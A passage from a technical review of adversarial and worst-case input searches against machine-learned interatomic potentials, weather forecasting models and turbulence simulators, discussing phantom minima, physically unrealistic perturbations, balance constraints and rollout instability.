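| 300 K, bias on all atoms except hydrogen | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.071 |

Heating the molecule to 1,200 K without the bias gave the best results, though the test data came from the same temperature. The advantage of the bias is that the user does not need to know what temperature is hot enough to change the molecule's shape without destroying it. The molecule does not appear to have fallen apart at 1,200 K under the classical reference force field, but Zaverkin and colleagues warn that heating could degrade molecules whose bonds can break.

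A continuous path connects every state in such a simulation to the starting arrangement, but the real molecule may not be able to follow that path, because the predicted forces may be wrong and the added bias does not exist in nature. In a test at 300 K on MIL-53(Al), a porous crystal whose pores can open and close, the bias made the crystal slowly expand and contract, with a period twice the length of the simulation. The bias was still useful for collecting training data. At 600 K and zero external pressure, the error in predicted stress was 37 megapascals with the bias and 91 without it. Applying a pressure of 250 megapascals instead of the bias gave an error of 43.

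### Aiming for a moderate error

Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks*, moved the atoms until the estimated force error on each one was close to a chosen value, instead of maximizing the uncertainty. They first calibrated the estimate by fitting a power law that converts ensemble disagreement into an actual error. A moderate target keeps the search in the range where they could check that conversion.

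On liquid water, the calibrated search produced arrangements whose average error was close to the target. Without calibration, the errors were about twice the target. The method was reliable for targets up to about 200 meV/Å. Above that, the true errors exceeded the target because the calibration data contained few errors of that size. Calibration needed an ensemble of about ten networks, although a few were enough for the search.

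Further filters removed arrangements with atoms closer than 0.75 Å, predicted forces above 40 eV/Å or DFT forces above 30 eV/Å. The DFT filter does not rely on the model under test, but it applies only to arrangements that passed the earlier filters. Starting from a single arrangement of 64 water molecules, one type of potential needed about 80 training arrangements to become stable in two-nanosecond simulations. Another type needed about 220 or 350, depending on the target.

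These are good results for training. As a test of a finished potential, the method is limited because it stops at the target error the user set. Finding the worst failure would require raising that target into the range where the estimated error is no longer reliable.

### Minima that exist only in the model

All these methods assume that disagreement or uncertainty will reveal large errors. Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, checked MACE, CHGNet and M3GNet against DFT and found errors that several models share. All three are universal potentials, which are trained to cover most of the periodic table.

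A stable crystal sits at a minimum, where the energy curves upward in every direction. If a learned potential wrongly predicts that the energy curves downward in one direction, the real minimum becomes a maximum along that direction, and the atoms move away from it to one side or the other. They may then settle in one of two minima that exist only in the model. For LiGe₂S, MACE predicted two such minima with a barrier between them, but DFT gave a single minimum, and both structures relaxed back to it.

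Liu, Wang and Shen repeated the test on ten model minima from several compounds and potentials. Nine, which they call phantom minima, relaxed back into a known DFT basin. The tenth stayed slightly displaced but matched the known crystal's structure, and its energy was within 1 meV per atom of the crystal's.

Agreement between the models did not reliably indicate a correct prediction. When the three models split two to one, the majority was right in 55 of the 57 cases where it predicted upward curvature, but in only 5 of the 56 where it predicted downward curvature. When all three predicted downward curvature, they were right in only 5 of 14 cases. The researchers chose directions from those in which each model predicted the lowest curvature, so these counts do not show how often the models are wrong about an arbitrary direction. A fourth potential, SevenNet-Omni, did not reproduce any of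 the three false instabilities on which they tested it.

A search that maximizes p × σ² could easily miss a phantom minimum. The low predicted energy makes the Boltzmann weight p high, but if the networks share the error, their predictions differ little and σ² is small. Liu, Wang and Shen found shared errors even across three different designs. The ensembles in the earlier studies are probably more prone to this problem, since their members had the same design and used the same data.

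Researchers can check a suspected direction with little computation by moving the atoms 0.01 Å each way along it and comparing the DFT forces at the two positions. In 18 new compounds, this test rejected 9 of the 12 downward curvatures that the models predicted and confirmed the other 3. It took 36 DFT calculations, compared with 780 for computing the curvature in every direction. But in one further case, a larger displacement along a rejected direction led to a separate DFT minimum, so the researchers recommend also relaxing the arrangement in DFT before discarding it.

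False minima are common in small molecules too. Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues (2025), in *Global properties of the energy landscape*, mapped the minima and transition states (the lowest passes between neighbouring minima) of six molecules, including aspirin and paracetamol. DFT gave 28 minima and 67 transition states. They then explored seven types of learned potential by rotating bonds and letting the atoms relax. They counted a result as unphysical if the pattern of bonds had changed or a hydrogen atom had more than one bond.

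Every learned potential produced unphysical minima, even though the moves were restricted to rotations, because the learned forces determined how the atoms moved once they began to relax. GFN2-xTB, a fast approximate quantum method, produced none under the same exploration, so the rotations alone do not explain the unphysical minima. All the learned potentials also missed more than half of the transition states.

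Adding arrangements from the paths between minima to the training data made the predicted energies and forces much more accurate at the true minima and transition states. For one pathway in salicylic acid at low temperature, it improved the predicted transition time by a factor of 10,000 for one type of potential and a million for another. But the retrained potentials had more unphysical minima than before, so lower error on the reference solver's states evidently does not prevent new false states from appearing elsewhere.

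### Searching over tests instead of arrangements

Two projects from 2026 search for failures at a higher level than the positions of atoms. In *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents proposed physical tests that a potential might fail, ran them on several potentials, and passed the most suspicious result to a human expert. The agents looked for disagreement between potentials and for violations of physical rules, such as the rule that atoms must repel at short range. They treated a violation as proof of an error, but disagreement only as grounds for suspicion.

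One finding was that MACE-MPA-0 overestimated the energy barrier for carbon monoxide leaving a copper surface. It predicted a barrier 0.208 eV above the energy of the separated molecule, compared with 0.022 eV in DFT at the same positions. These positions are ordinary, since any escaping molecule has to pass through the region above the surface. By the usual exponential rule for reaction rates, the extra 0.186 eV would slow the molecule's escape more than a thousandfold at 300 K. The standard benchmark would miss this error because it checks only the binding energy at the surface, which the model predicted to within 0.04 eV of experiment.

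Another search found that MACE-MPA-0 gave some molecules on metal surfaces a higher energy than the separated pieces. This happened in 27 of 40 combinations of certain metals with molecules containing oxygen or fluorine, and in none of 72 other combinations. The agents traced it to training data that mixed two incompatible versions of DFT, a problem other researchers had already reported.

The agents also had to run an "impact probe" to test whether a failure matters in a realistic application. For example, SevenNet-Omni made isolated pairs of antimony atoms attract each other too strongly at a distance of 4.5 Å, judging by the other potentials. Inside a solid, the effect was no larger than the differences between those potentials, so it would matter mainly in a thin gas. With this approach, researchers can judge a failure by its consequences without deciding in advance which inputs are realizable.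 The approach is weaker when models share an error, because the agents were instructed that if every potential shows the same anomaly, "the protocol rather than the model is suspect". They would therefore tend to dismiss the shared false instabilities that Liu, Wang and Shen found.

In *Proof-Carrying Materials*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) searched over chemical compositions. They placed the atoms of 5,000 materials at artificial positions based on the golden ratio, and counted a potential as failing on a material if it predicted a force above 50 eV/Å. CHGNet failed on 31% of the materials, MACE on 73% and TensorNet on 76%, and the forces they predicted were almost uncorrelated.

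These figures do not measure error, because the true forces at such positions can be enormous. For an alloy of seven parts copper to one part zinc, DFT gave a force of 557 eV/Å and CHGNet gave 36 eV/Å. CHGNet underestimated the force by a factor of 15 but would pass the 50 eV/Å test, while a potential that predicted the correct force would fail it. Basu and Chakraborty argue that a model with the right physics should predict forces of about the right size anywhere, which is a fair demand on a perfect model. But no real alloy would hold its atoms in such positions, and Cezar and colleagues would have discarded any arrangement with forces above 30 eV/Å.

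Basu and Chakraborty present the project as an example of Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks proofs. Their computer-checked proofs take as axioms that DFT is accurate to 0.1 eV per atom and that the learned potential stays within 2.0 eV per atom inside a stated range of compositions. Support for these axioms comes from the tests rather than the proofs.

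### When a structure search returns the unreal state

An arrangement of atoms that never occurs in nature can still matter if an optimizer returns it. Chemists use learned potentials to search for a compound's most stable crystal, the arrangement with the lowest energy. Suppose the real crystal has an energy of −5.0 eV per atom, and the potential predicts this correctly. If the potential also predicts −5.2 for an impossible arrangement whose true energy is −4.0, the search will report the impossible one. A test restricted to realizable arrangements would miss the error that made the search fail.

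*Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization* (2026) describes using 12 universal potentials to search for the structure of silver perchlorate (AgClO₄). All 12 produced many false minima that were much too deep and contained separate oxygen molecules. The paper suggests checking such arrangements with DFT early, before they dominate an evolutionary search. *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials* (2026) also found false minima in some potentials, and no penalty in others for atoms being too close together. Planners that choose actions with a learned simulator can go wrong in the same way.

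The right energy for the weighting therefore depends on how people will use the potential. A test of its accuracy on states that a real molecule occupies should weight those states by their true energy, for which predicted energy is a flawed substitute. Predicted energy is better for testing the potential's use in a structure search, because the optimizer will follow the same predictions. To find errors that all the networks share, the search would still need to replace the disagreement term with some comparison against DFT.

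The usual safeguard is to relax the final candidates again in DFT. *Global structure searches under varying temperatures and pressures* (2025) did this for silicon and removed duplicates, which would merge phantom minima that fall into the same basin. This check can reject false candidates, but it cannot find real structures that the search missed. The silicon search did not find Si-XI, a known structure that DFT predicts is the most stable over part of the pressure range, and the researchers had to add it themselves. DFT also has errors. The searches with 12 universal potentials found three candidates with unexpectedly low DFT energies. One was a robust improvement on the known structure, but the other two appeared to be artefacts of the approximation in DFT.

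## Weather models and the test of a second model

Forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere, unlike a chemist, who chooses a simulated molecule's starting arrangement and so knows it exactly. They start each forecast from an estimate, and an adversarial search can be limited to starting states within the estimate's likely error.

The estimate, called an analysis, gives temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at every point of a global grid. Few instruments sit on grid points, so forecasters use data assimilation to combine recent observations, most of them from satellites, with the background, a short forecast from the previous analysis. They look for a state that fits both, giving less weight to whichever has the larger expected error.

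A reanalysis applies the same procedure to past decades. All the forecasting models searched in the studies below were trained on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

### Extreme forecasts from very small changes

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) searched for starting states that make GenCast, a diffusion model from Google, predict extreme weather where none was coming. GenCast takes two states 12 hours apart and generates the next one in 40 denoising steps. Tracing a gradient through all 40 would take too much computation, so they used two steps at randomly chosen noise levels.

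The search could change every variable at every grid point, within two limits. The change to each variable had to average zero over the globe, and its standard deviation over the grid could not exceed a threshold. Imgrund and colleagues set the threshold so that the noise in the analysis rose by at most 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. They regard this as a cautious estimate of what someone controlling one of the roughly 100 weather satellites could do.

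They chose 100 large cities and random dates in 2022, and changed the starting state two days before each date. At the full limit, the search raised the forecast by an average of 30.7 m/s for wind, 24.6 °C for temperature and 221 mm for 12-hour rainfall. Increasing the noise by about 0.08% was enough to reach their threshold for extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for rain. The search could also hide real events, moving the forecast landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans and erasing the European heat wave of 2006. The altered heat wave forecast, however, showed an unnaturally mild 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea.

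Imgrund and colleagues then asked whether a statistical test could detect the changes by comparing the variance of the noise in the analysis with its expected value. The test would catch 3.07% of the changes that produced extreme wind, 2.96% for temperature and 0.20% for rain. It assumes that the defender knows the normal error variance exactly, which no forecaster does. But it measures only the total amount of noise, so it cannot distinguish a carefully arranged pattern from random errors of the same size.

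The limit on spread also applies to the globe as a whole, so a change confined to 65 of the 65,160 grid points could be about 32 times as large there as one spread evenly over all of them.

The shift in the forecast is a fair measure of the harm but not of GenCast's error, as with faulty readings in the heat exchanger. The real atmosphere also amplifies small differences, and Imgrund and colleagues did not run a physics-based model from the altered states to find out how much of the 30.7 m/s came from GenCast alone. The search also edited the finished analysis, whereas an attacker could alter only the observations that go into it. They acknowledge this gap but consider their limits conservative enough to cover it.

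### Wind, pressure and temperature in balance

Limits on separate variables ignore the physical relations between them. In hydrostatic balance, the pressure at each height supports the weight of the air above. Warm air is less dense and takes up more room, so the vertical distance between two pressure levels depends on the average temperature T of the air between them:

Z₂ − Z₁ = (RT/g) ln(p₁/p₂),

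where Z is the height of a level, p is its pressure, R is the gas constant for air and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the air between 500 and 300 hectopascals (hPa) warms by 1 °C, the two levels move about 15 m further apart.

Away from the equator, a second relation, geostrophic balance, links wind to pressure. The wind blows roughly along lines of equal height on a pressure level, and its speed is proportional to the level's slope. At 45 degrees latitude, an extra 1 m/s of wind across a band 1,000 km wide requires an extra height difference of about 10 m between the band's two sides.

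*Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance* (2025) calls hydrostatic balance the most fundamental and best-satisfied balance in atmospheric dynamics. The balance holds very closely for circulations more than 20 km across, a scale far smaller than the cells of GenCast's one-degree grid. The paper also notes that learned weather models generally include no physical constraints.

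The limits in the GenCast study do not preserve either balance. A search could warm a layer of air without moving the pressure levels around it, or speed up the wind without tilting them, and every variable would still stay within its own limit. The gradients that guide the search are unlikely to prevent this. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) cites earlier work that found unphysical behaviour in the derivatives of two other models, GraphCast and NeuralGCM.

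Data assimilation tends to preserve balance. *A unified neural background-error covariance model* (2025) describes an experiment with a single observation of the height of the 500 hPa level. The correction changed both the heights and the winds, in geostrophic balance, and the changes at different levels were consistent with hydrostatic balance. A false observation would therefore probably change the analysis in a balanced way, which allows a much narrower set of changes than the GenCast search could make.

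An unbalanced state could still appear as an analysis. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) notes that analyses are not expected to be strictly consistent, because assimilation pulls the state towards the observations. It therefore tests whether the learned model Bris departs from balance substantially more than analyses and physics-based forecasts do. An adversarial search could use the same standard and reject any state less balanced than analyses usually are.

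The changes to GenCast's input are so small that they would probably pass this test. But the real atmosphere disperses small imbalances as waves. If GenCast turns one into a hurricane, its physics is wrong, and running a physics-based model from the same state would reveal the error.

A search could also restore balance after each step, a form of projection. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) applies such an adjustment to weather models without retraining them, though its purpose is to keep long forecasts stable.

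### Restrictions on FourCastNet and GraphCast

Two other studies from late 2025 restricted the search by variable, by region and by the size of the change at each point. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, which predicts 20 variables. They tried to make its 24-hour forecast look like the weather expected four days later. One version of the search could change only the temperature two metres above the ground, and another was further limited to a patch over South America. Penalties discouraged extreme values and abrupt jumps.

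Changing only temperature over the whole globe worked about as well as changing all 20 variables. Wind and surface pressure, which are correlated with temperature, stayed the same. Arif and colleagues consider this an advantage because an observer would see fewer discrepancies. But it makes the input less physically realizable, since a real temperature change on that scale would normally come with changes in wind and surface pressure.

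They also report that the change was only 0.565 times as large as random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, which FourCastNet tolerates. If, as their formula implies, the noise is spread over all 20 variables while the change is concentrated in one, the typical change to that variable was about 0.76 standard deviations, more than twice the noise. The regional search altered the forecast over South America, but the result did not resemble the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model mixes information between regions and dilutes a local change.

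In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) tried to move the tropical cyclones in forecasts from GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model. They searched for changes to the input pressure, wind, temperature and heights of pressure levels of up to three standard deviations at any point, with weights that favoured changes near the original and target tracks.

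To check realism, they compared the altered inputs for ten cyclones with the range of values in data on 285 cyclones. Wind and sea-level pressure stayed within the range. The paper says the heights of the pressure levels slightly exceeded it. At 500 hPa, the highest altered height was about 430 m above the highest in the data, and at 300 hPa it was about 770 m above. If surface pressure stayed the same, hydrostatic balance would require the air below the 500 hPa level to be about 21 °C warmer, on average, than in the data's most extreme case. The paper lists temperature among the altered variables only at 300 and 500 hPa, so the search apparently could not warm the air below those levels.

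Their anomaly test may miss the inconsistency because it checks each variable separately. At a 5% false-positive rate, it flagged 30% of the altered inputs, and at a 1% rate it flagged none. After they reweighted the variables using examples of the attack, it flagged 80% at the 5% rate but still none at the 1% rate.

| Study | What the search could change | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues, GenCast | All variables, everywhere | Mean and spread of each variable |
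| Arif and colleagues, FourCastNet | Near-surface temperature, everywhere or in one region | Penalties on extremes and roughness |
| Deng and colleagues, GraphCast | Pressure, wind, temperature and heights at selected levels | Three standard deviations at each point |

Deng and colleagues also considered whether GraphCast can produce a desired forecast. They first edited the forecast directly until cyclone-tracking software detected the target track, then searched for a starting state from which GraphCast would produce that forecast. The search matched 65% of target tracks, compared with 75% for direct editing. They suggest that some edited forecasts may not be "realizable by GraphCast from any feasible perturbation" of its two input states.

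For Hurricane Zeta, the search could remove the storm from the forecast or move its track to targets averaging 180 or 240 km away. At 480 km it matched only the first part of the target track, and at 755 km it matched none of it. A suitable starting state may still exist for the failed targets, since a gradient search can miss one. The search also tests only what GraphCast can produce. The real atmosphere might be able to produce a track that GraphCast cannot, or the reverse.

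### Searching for the best starting state

The same kind of search can look for starting states that make a forecast as accurate as possible. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, started GraphCast from ERA5 and used gradients to adjust the starting state until the forecast matched the weather that followed. They did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020. Forecasters could not do this in real time, because it requires knowing the later weather.

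The ten-day error fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% for every start time. With higher numerical precision and a longer search, forecasts kept some skill for 33 days, although forecasters have long put the limit at about two weeks. The search might have corrected errors in ERA5, bringing the starting state closer to the real one. Or it might have exploited the model, as an adversarial search does, by finding a false state whose errors cancel GraphCast's own.

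Part of the correction seems to fix real errors in the starting states. The changes were about as large as typical errors in an analysis. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather-balloon data suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. However, adding this average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

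Vonich and Hakim also argue that their search is less prone to adversarial effects because it minimizes the error instead of maximizing it. This is not very convincing, since Arif and colleagues also minimize the distance between a forecast and a target, only with a false target instead of a true one. A better argument is that Vonich and Hakim's forecast had to match 56 consecutive states, while an attack usually has to match one.

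The researchers tested the corrections by giving the improved starting states to Pangu-Weather, a Huawei model with a different design. Its average improvement peaked at four days, when the error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some forecasts became worse. In an earlier study of a single heat wave, the two models had improved by about the same amount, which suggested that model error was unimportant.

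The difference between 62% and 21% probably overstates how much the search exploited GraphCast. Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two optimized input states and has no input for vertical wind or rainfall. The states also had to be interpolated to its finer grid, and it has its own biases. Even a correction that brought the starting state closer to the truth could therefore help Pangu-Weather less than GraphCast.

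Vonich and Hakim repeated the search for 12 dates with a different reanalysis, NASA's MERRA-2, and found similar gains. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on scoring GraphCast against its own training data. The search could still have exploited the model, because GraphCast still made the forecasts.

### Correcting the model instead of the state

In a November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast for each date. They used low-rank adaptation, which adds a small correction to each of a network's weight matrices. The correction to an m × n matrix is the product of an m × 2 matrix and a 2 × n matrix, so it has far fewer adjustable numbers than the original. For GraphCast, the corrections had about 180,000 adjustable numbers in total, compared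 with 10.8 million in the starting state.

Over 36 dates in 2017, adjusting the model reduced the ten-day forecast loss by 76%, adjusting the starting state reduced it by 79%, and adjusting both reduced it by 80%. An accurate forecast therefore does not show whether the state or the model was wrong, because correcting either one can make up for errors in both. Forecasters met this problem long before machine learning. In 2005, researchers found that different measures of forecast error led to very different corrections to the starting state, even though the forecasts improved about equally.

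Varying the penalties to shift the correction towards the state or the model did not settle the question. GraphCast's average error in the height of the 500 hPa level fell by 74 to 80% at every setting. As the penalties moved more of the correction into the state, the gain from correcting the state alone rose from 29% to 75% in GraphCast but only from 8% to 13% in Pangu-Weather, so most of the added benefit was specific to GraphCast.

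### Accepting only changes that help both models

Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather during the search itself. At each step, they used GraphCast's gradients to compute candidate changes to the state and to the model's weights. They then ran a ten-day forecast from the changed state with each model and compared the height of the 500 hPa level in each forecast with ERA5.

- If both forecasts improve, the search keeps the change to the state.
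- If only GraphCast's forecast improves, it discards the change to the state and keeps the change to GraphCast's weights.
- If only Pangu-Weather's forecast improves, it discards both changes.
- If neither improves, it discards both and continues.

The search accepted 17% of the proposals as changes to the state and 45% as changes to the weights during the first 200 steps, which fitted five-day forecasts. In the next 200 steps, which fitted ten-day forecasts, these shares fell to 10% and 22%.

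The table gives the average reduction in error over the ten days.

| Correction | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| State, found without the gate | 79% | 14% |
| State, found with the gate | 31% | 21% |
| State and weights together, found with the gate | 75% | – |

The gate narrowed the gap between the models from 64 to 10 percentage points, mostly because GraphCast's gain fell by 48 points, while Pangu-Weather's rose by only 7. Almost all of GraphCast's lost gain returned when the adjusted weights were also used, as expected if the gate had moved corrections for GraphCast's own errors out of the state.

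GraphCast's adjusted weights, though, work only with the state that the search found alongside them. With the original ERA5 state, they improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse on the fifth. Vonich and Hakim say that the weights may overfit.

Pangu-Weather's 21% is also weaker evidence than the earlier 14%. In the gated search, the same score was used to choose which changes to keep and to report Pangu-Weather's improvement, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Stopping the ordinary search early can do as well. On half of the dates, the best state from any point in the ordinary search helped Pangu-Weather more than the best gated state did. With the gate, however, nobody has to know when to stop, and the two models' gains were more similar on all 36 dates.

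### Noise that the model removes

The search in the follow-up study also penalizes small-scale noise in the starting state. Learned weather models tend to smooth out such noise in their first step, so it barely changes the forecast, and an objective based on the forecast doesn't lead the search to remove it. Vonich and Hakim had seen rapidly decaying noise of this kind in their first study, which had no such penalty.

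The penalty squares the discrete Laplacian of the changes, which at each point is the sum of the changes at the four neighbours minus four times the change at the point itself. The Laplacian is zero for a uniform change or a steady slope, and 8 or −8 at every point for a checkerboard of +1 and −1. The checkerboard's penalty is about 6,700 times that of a wave 20 grid points long with the same mean square. The search can therefore still make broad corrections, but grid-scale noise is heavily penalized.

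Weather models differ in how well they remove noise. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) added random noise to each variable, as large as that variable's standard deviation. Two models, Aurora and SFNO, cleaned up the input and then produced realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but settled into unrealistic fields, while the noise severely disrupted GraphCast's predictions.

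Vonich and Hakim cite this study in support of their penalty, although GraphCast did badly in it. In their first study, they added noise to GraphCast's pressure-level heights at about a quarter of the typical analysis error, and the noise shrank before it grew. The size of the noise probably explains the different results. A search that stays within analysis error is closer to their first study.

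Lehmann and colleagues even started Aurora from a picture of a cat, and its forecast still became realistic. A realistic forecast is therefore no evidence that the starting state was realistic, so a realizability check has to examine the starting state. The noise penalty checks it only for roughness, so a broad, smooth change to the temperature with no matching change in the heights would incur almost no penalty.

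### What agreement between two models proves

If a change to the starting state improves both models' forecasts, it is less likely to exploit a fault peculiar to one model. But GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both learned from ERA5, and the search scores their forecasts against it, so a change could pass this test by fitting errors in ERA5.

Suppose the true temperature in some region is 10 °C and the analysis gives 9 °C. Both models have learned to cool the region by 0.5 °C too much over the first day, and GraphCast cools it by a further 0.3 °C. The best starting temperature is then 10.8 °C for GraphCast and 10.5 °C for Pangu-Weather. Raising the temperature from 9 °C improves both models' forecasts until it reaches 10.5 °C, where the gate stops it. The gate removes the error that comes from GraphCast alone but keeps the one that the models share, so the accepted state is 0.5 °C too warm.

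The gate can also reject a correct change. If Pangu-Weather instead warmed the region by 0.7 °C too much, its best starting temperature would be 9.3 °C, and the search would stop there even though the true temperature is 10 °C. Disagreement between the models therefore doesn't prove that a state is false. A correction that works in both models may also fail to bring the state closer to the truth, because the models can share errors. For example, three learned potentials of different designs agreed on false instabilities in crystals.

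Vonich and Hakim say much the same about their own results and call for tests against independent observations and more models. They also now question their earlier interpretation of the 30-day forecasts as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for that long, because they cannot clearly separate meaningful corrections from overfitting.

A physics-based model would be a more independent check, because it is not trained on ERA5. But the European centre produced ERA5 with its own physics-based model, so that model may share some of ERA5's errors. A model from another centre would be better, and observations that ERA5 did not use would be better still.

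A second model can stand in for the reference solver in a search for the worst forecast, as ensemble disagreement did for molecules. If GraphCast predicts a hurricane from an altered state and the second model does not, the state is worth running through a physics-based model. If both predict it, the atmosphere may really be that sensitive, or the two networks may share a weakness, since adversarial inputs sometimes transfer between networks. The forecasts do not show in either case whether the atmosphere could have been in the altered state.

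### Growing patterns from random noise

Another way to restrict the search is to allow only changes built from patterns that grow in the forecast. Forecasting centres have used such patterns, called singular vectors, for decades to explore how errors in the starting state might spread. The usual method of finding them needs a linearized version of the forecast model and a second version that runs backwards. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (Winkler and Denhard, 2025) finds them using only ordinary runs of Pangu-Weather.

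Write M(x) for the model's forecast from state x one day ahead, v for a pattern of changes and h for its size. The basic quantity is the difference between two forecasts,

M(x + hv) − M(x),

which shows what a day of simulated weather does to the pattern. The calculation then runs as follows.

1. Start with random noise as v, and compute the difference.
2. Subtract any part of the difference that repeats an earlier pattern, and rescale what remains.
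3. Add this new pattern to the same starting state x, run the model again, and repeat.
4. Record in a small matrix how the model turns each pattern into a combination of the others.
5. Use the matrix to find the combinations that grow most over the day.

Repeated runs make the growing patterns stand out because the others shrink. If each run makes one pattern 1.5 times as large and halves another, the ratio of the first to the second triples with each run and grows by a factor of 81 after four. Winkler and Denhard processed eight noise fields in parallel for 12 rounds. This reduced about 13 million variables north of 35 degrees latitude to 96 patterns, of which somewhat less than a third grew.

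The leading patterns look like weather, with temperature changes concentrated near the ground and wind changes in the jet streams. When the researchers ran the method for the whole globe, the patterns disappeared from the tropics, even though the method had no instruction to avoid that region. In daily tests over three months, the leading patterns grew from the first day. Pangu-Weather strongly damped random noise in its first step, and the noise took about four days to regain its original size.

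An adversarial search could vary the amounts of, for example, the ten leading patterns instead of millions of separate values. The search could then make little use of grid-scale noise, and it would change wind and temperature together in combinations that the model itself produces. It would also need no gradients. However, Winkler and Denhard looked for growth. Like the output change in the heat-exchanger search, growth does not measure error, since the real atmosphere may amplify the same patterns.

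The patterns are also only as realistic as the model that produced them. Winkler and Denhard judged them by their shape, location and growth, and did not run them in a physics-based model. Doing so would be a useful check before using the patterns to define an admissible set, because a learned model can amplify directions that the real dynamics would damp.

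## Turbulence models that leave the realistic states by themselves

Dai and colleagues measured how strongly a learned simulator of turbulence amplifies small changes that the real flow would leave unchanged or damp. In the worst direction, the network multiplied a change by 2.86 in one step, while the largest factor they found for the true dynamics was 1.036. Such a simulator reaches unrealistic states without any adversary, because its own small errors grow during a rollout.

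### The attractor and the training data

The flow fills a cube that is periodic in all three directions, and a random force stirs it at the largest scales. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, and viscosity turns the motion of the smallest into heat. Eventually, energy enters and leaves the flow at the same average rate. The velocity fields that occur from then on make up the flow's attractor.

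The reference solver computes this flow on a grid of 128 points in each direction. Dai and colleagues ran it 16 times with different random forcing and started recording each run after about 12 turnover times. A turnover time is roughly how long a large eddy takes to rotate once, and it equals 20 steps of the learned simulator. By the time recording began, each run had settled into its long-term behaviour, so all of the roughly 1,800 training frames lie on the attractor.

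As a simpler example, suppose a point moves around a circle of radius 1, and the true law halves any distance from the circle at each step. If all the training data lie on the circle, a network can learn the motion around it perfectly and still multiply any distance from it by 2.86 at each step. An error of 0.001 would then grow to about 1.6 in seven steps, while under the true law it would shrink to less than 0.00001. An adversarial search confined to the circle would find no error, because the network is accurate there.

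### Blow-up, freezing and drift

The main simulator is a U-Net, a network design borrowed from image processing, with 28 million parameters. It predicts the next velocity and pressure fields from the current ones, with an error of about 5% after one step. One rollout blew up, with kinetic energy rising from 1.01 times its initial value at step 5 to 32.6 times at step 20.

Other simulators freeze, meaning that they return almost the same field at every step. A Fourier neural operator trained on the same data kept its energy in a plausible range for 408 steps but had stopped moving by step 17. Dai and colleagues therefore counted a rollout as failed if either of two things happened:

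- its energy left the range from about one seventh to seven times the initial value;
- it changed by less than 3% per step for three steps in a row.

Both limits are generous, since the real flow changes by 10 to 25% per step and its energy stays between 0.70 and 1.36 times the average.

A rollout can also drift, meaning that it keeps moving with a plausible energy but its statistics are wrong. Neither limit detects this. One drifting rollout reached twenty times the correct enstrophy, a measure of swirling motion that depends heavily on the small eddies.

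Chaos cannot explain the early failures. When two solver runs start 0.1% apart, the difference between them takes about 23 steps to grow by a factor of 2.7. At that rate, an initial error of 5% would grow to only about 14% by the time the U-Net blows up.

### Growth in the network and in the flow

To find the source of the growth, Dai and colleagues perturbed a state by 0.1% of its size, advanced it one step, and compared the size of the perturbation before and after the step.

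| Direction of the change | Solver | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Worst direction found for each | 1.036 | 2.86 |
| Random noise | 0.417 | 1.04 |
| The U-Net's own typical error | 0.94 | 1.06 |

If the factors in the last row held for 20 steps, the U-Net's error would triple under the network's dynamics but shrink by about 70% under the real flow's. The network also keeps small-scale noise that viscosity would mostly remove in one step.

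The solver's 1.036 is the largest growth factor found, but some directions must at times grow slightly faster, because growth by a factor of 2.7 in 23 steps averages 1.044 per step. Both figures are still far below 2.86.

The network's worst direction is almost perpendicular to the solver's, with a cosine of at most 0.004. In a space of about six million velocity values, any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so this suggests the network's weakness is unrelated to the flow's own instability. A search restricted to the patterns that grow fastest in a physics-based model would therefore probably miss this weakness.

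Across seven versions of the U-Net, those with larger worst-case amplification generally failed sooner (a rank correlation of −0.93, but from only seven versions). One-step error did not predict how long a version would last. The version that lasted longest had the highest one-step validation loss of any U-Net, 1.7 times the baseline's. *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (2026) likewise found, for three designs and five families of equations, that ordinary accuracy did not predict robustness. For the Navier–Stokes equations, the main failure was instability in rollouts.

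### States the solver can start from

The solver can start from any velocity field that conserves fluid volume at every point and contains no detail finer than the solver can handle. Dai and colleagues make a field meet these conditions by removing the finest third of the wavenumbers in each direction, then subtracting the part of the velocity that would create or destroy fluid. The equations of motion then determine how the field evolves, whether or not the flow would ever produce that field.

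Suppose an engineer takes a real turbulent field, adds random noise equal to 5% of its size, and applies both steps. The result is a valid starting point for the solver, but the real flow would practically never contain so much fine-scale noise, because viscosity removes it too quickly.

Whether such a state is realizable in the strict sense depends partly on how the flow began. The solver's runs pass through states off the attractor before they settle, and a laboratory flow could do the same just after it is switched on. A flow that has been running for a long time should not reach such states unless something disturbs it.

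### A search without the solver

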